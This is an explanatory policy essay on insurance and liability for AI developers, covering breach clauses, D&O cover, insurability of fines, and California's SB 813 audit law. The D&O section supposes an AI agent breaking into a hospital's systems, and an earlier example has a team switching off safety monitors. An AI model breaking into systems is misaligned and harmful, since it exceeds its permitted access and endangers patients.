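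Compulsory car insurance already works this way in many places. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, an insurer generally has to pay an injured pedestrian even if the driver lied to get the policy, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. Many American states have a similar rule for the minimum cover that drivers must carry.

The pay-first rule also gives the insurer more reason to check for breaches. If the insurer can refuse to pay, the developer's breach saves it $2 billion, so it has little reason to look for one before the accident. If it has to pay first, the same breach costs it $1.4 billion.

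If the chance of a claim is 1% a year and one claim in four follows a breach, this protection raises the insurer's expected payout from $15 million to $18.5 million, because the insurer can no longer refuse those claims. Careful developers would bear part of the extra $3.5 million unless the insurer could tell them from careless ones. Insurers already reluctant to cover AI might also offer lower limits. Applying the rule only to compulsory cover would reduce that problem, since insurers could still refuse claims under any additional cover a developer chose to buy.

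### What a company writes on its application

An insurer can also refuse a claim because of something the company wrote when it applied. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* reports that underwriters now ask AI companies for test results and their rules on human supervision of AI. If the policy incorporates the answers, a wrong answer may count as a broken warranty, a promise that must be exactly true for the cover to apply. The insurer may also cancel the policy retroactively, and PropertyCasualty360 (2026) warns that a company risks this if it fails to disclose its existing AI exposures.

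Small differences in wording can determine whether a company has broken a promise to its insurer. Suppose a company signs its application in January, and in June one team switches off the monitor for a hazardous test. If the application said "We have a rule requiring monitors on every hazardous test," the statement would still be true. If it said "We run monitors on every hazardous test," the statement was true in January, so the insurer would have to show that it was also a promise about the future. If it said "We will run monitors on every hazardous test," the company would plainly have broken its promise.

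David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, told Help Net Security that a risk manager can more easily vouch for the rules a company has than for whether its staff follow them. That is sensible advice for the company, but an insurer learns much less from an answer about rules than from one about practice. For example, OpenAI could truthfully have said before the Hugging Face breach that it had monitors.

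Halbreich also wants policies to penalise only important misstatements made knowingly. The company itself would lose cover only if certain named people knew the truth. This is fair to a company whose risk manager made an honest mistake, but it also gives the company a reason to keep bad news from the named people.

The way insurers date claims gives companies another reason to keep fewer records. Many liability policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover claims that arrive during the policy year, even if the error happened earlier. When two claims arise from the same error, the insurer may treat both as having arrived on the date of the first. A company that dismissed the first complaint without telling its insurer may then have no cover for the second. A log of early complaints that helps engineers find the fault also helps the insurer show that the claims are related.

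These predictions are based on incentives, and nobody has measured how much those incentives affect record-keeping at AI companies. A policy could reverse the incentives by covering any problem that the developer logs and reports promptly, and treating failure to log a problem as the breach. CFIUS already does something similar by going easier on companies that report their own violations.

Britain has also reduced the penalty for honest mistakes. Under its Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can reduce a payment in proportion if the business's wrong answer was neither deliberate nor reckless and the correct answer would have led the insurer to charge more. An insurer that charged $90 million when it would have charged $120 million would pay three-quarters of a $2 billion claim, or $1.5 billion. The developer in the earlier example could cover the remaining $500 million from the $600 million it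 had left.

### David Sacks and directors' insurance

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the voluntary White House Accord. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, he wrote on social media that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety issue reported internally under the Accord to deny directors-and-officers (D&O) cover, which protects executives against personal claims over how they ran the company. The Journal paraphrases his post and does not specify the circumstances or policy terms.

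Under common policy terms, an unfixed safety problem isn't by itself a reason to refuse a claim. Hunton's *Navigating ‘Capacity’ in D&O Claims* explains that some policies cover "wrongful acts" and define them to include neglect and breach of duty. Ignoring an auditor's warning could be either. But PropertyCasualty360 warns that failures of oversight, such as using an untested model, may not be covered.

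The aftermath of the 737 MAX crashes supports the broader reading. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system of monitoring and reporting, as Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains. Boeing's shareholders alleged that the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety and no channel for internal complaints to reach it. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the D&O insurers paid, according to Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026). Because the case settled, no court made a final finding of bad faith, which D&O policies usually require before they exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

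Sacks's argument is stronger when a policy comes up for renewal. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer has left its monitors off, and the board does nothing. In July the company renews its D&O policy and answers "no" when the insurer asks whether any director knows of facts that could lead to a claim. In September an agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the share price falls and shareholders sue. The insurer can use the March report to show that the answer was false.

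The company could have avoided this by disclosing the report, although the insurer might then have excluded the problem it described or charged more. Many D&O policies also let a company notify its insurer of a possible claim. If the company had done so before July, the old policy might have covered the lawsuit. Sacks is right that an internal report can help an insurer refuse a claim, but this usually happens because the company concealed the report.

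This probably wouldn't put much pressure on the Accord's signers. A company that can afford to usually pays its executives' legal costs itself. Nvidia, one of the signers, has up to $900 million of cover for its directors and officers but none to reimburse the company for paying their costs, according to National Law Review's *Nvidia's Insurance Blind Spot*. It also has no cover for securities claims against the company itself, so it may have to pay those from its cash reserves, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia's Insurance Protects Board But Not Company Coffers From Litigation* (2026). The executives' cover generally applies only when Nvidia can't pay their costs or the law forbids it to. If an insurer refused to cover an ordinary claim against an Nvidia director, the company would probably pay.

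D&O insurance also does little for third parties. Boeing's shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, so the $237.5 million went to Boeing and not to the families of people who died in the crashes.

Executives might respond to Sacks's warning by discouraging written reports, but that could hurt them in court. In August 2026 the same Delaware judge dismissed a second suit against Boeing's directors and officers, this time over the Alaska Airlines emergency. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* confirms the dismissal. Exame attributes the different result to what the board had done and recorded beforehand. A director who avoided recording problems to protect the company's insurance would have less evidence of having tried to fix them.

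### Can insurance pay a fine?

Whether insurance can cover a penalty depends on the law as well as the policy. California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution in cases that the attorney general brings under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Attorney General Bonta is seeking the maximum penalty under those laws, up to $2,500 per violation, from OpenAI, which probably couldn't pass it on to an insurer. The ban doesn't expressly cover SB 53's separate penalty of up to $1 million, but California also forbids insurance for wilful acts. Britain's financial regulator forbids the firms it supervises from insuring against its fines.

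Insuring a fine can remove most of its deterrent effect. With a 50% chance of detection, a $138 million fine would deter breaches worth up to $69 million. If a policy paid everything above a $10 million deductible, the fine would deter only breaches worth up to $5 million.

Supporters of such cover can reply that an insurer that covers fines has a reason to check that its customers comply. QBE's cover for European AI fines, for example, depends on compliance. That condition is much less objectionable here than in liability insurance, because if QBE refuses to pay a fine, the developer pays it and no injured person loses compensation. A government can therefore ban insurance for fines without weakening third parties' protection, as long as it still allows insurance for damages.

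### What became of California's SB 813

Some lawmakers want to give companies that undergo safety audits an advantage in court. California's Senate Bill 813 began as the boldest such proposal, but accounts of what happened to it conflict. In an essay of 29 July 2026, Weil wrote that the bill had "failed this session". CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* later reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it.

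The legislative record shows that SB 813 became law. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, and it became Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also lists it as passed. Weil wrote a month before the final vote and described an early version of the bill, with a liability shield that lawmakers later removed.

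Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued for injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that its model was certified at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this an "immunity shield". It also noted that the bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed that version.

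A later version replaced the shield with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Lawmakers then dropped the presumption too. The final law requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors whose expertise the state has recognised. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, who may charge them market rates but not a fee that depends on the result. An executive order has moved the deadline for the criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

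Only one sentence of the shield remains, and it covers lawsuits over harm from AI. In those lawsuits, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq describes the meaning as unclear but suggests courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

The sentence applies to any audit that took place, whether or not the developer passed it. An audit could also help the victim. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to list faults and how to fix them in their reports, and to keep the reports for ten years. If the victim's lawyers obtain a report, they may be able to show that the developer knew about a fault and did not fix it.

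### Should an audit help a developer in court?

Connecticut has gone further than California, according to Weil. A law enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court but not shield them completely.

The main argument for such credit is that it gives developers a reason to pay for audits that the law doesn't require. It could also make the duty of care clearer. A small company may not know what a jury would consider reasonable for an AI agent, and a recognised standard would at least give it a target. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California would create its own standards while national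 and international ones were still developing.

Weil objects that a liability shield encourages developers to do only what earns the certificate, whereas ordinary liability would encourage any precaution worth its cost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee added that immunity makes injured people absorb losses they are not responsible for.

Legal credit can also mislead an insurer's customers about what makes them safer. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, and victims who sue would win half the time.

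| Effect of the audit | Expected harm each year | Insurer's expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | $20 million | $10 million |
| Halves the risk, with no credit in court | $10 million | $5 million |
| Leaves the risk unchanged but halves victims' chance of winning | $20 million | $5 million |

Both audits save the insurer $5 million, so it could offer the same discount for either. But only one makes anyone safer, while the other halves what victims can expect to collect without reducing the danger they face. If that audit is cheaper, developers have a strong incentive to choose it.

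It would be safer to reward audits by reducing the fines a developer owes the state, or any punitive damages, without reducing compensation for actual losses. A developer would still have a reason to hire an auditor, and an injured person would lose nothing if the auditor was too lenient. California's final text is less dangerous than the first version because it lets each court decide how much weight to give an audit. If Connecticut's certificates make it much harder for victims to win lawsuits, the pilot could lower companies' insurance premiums without making their products safer.
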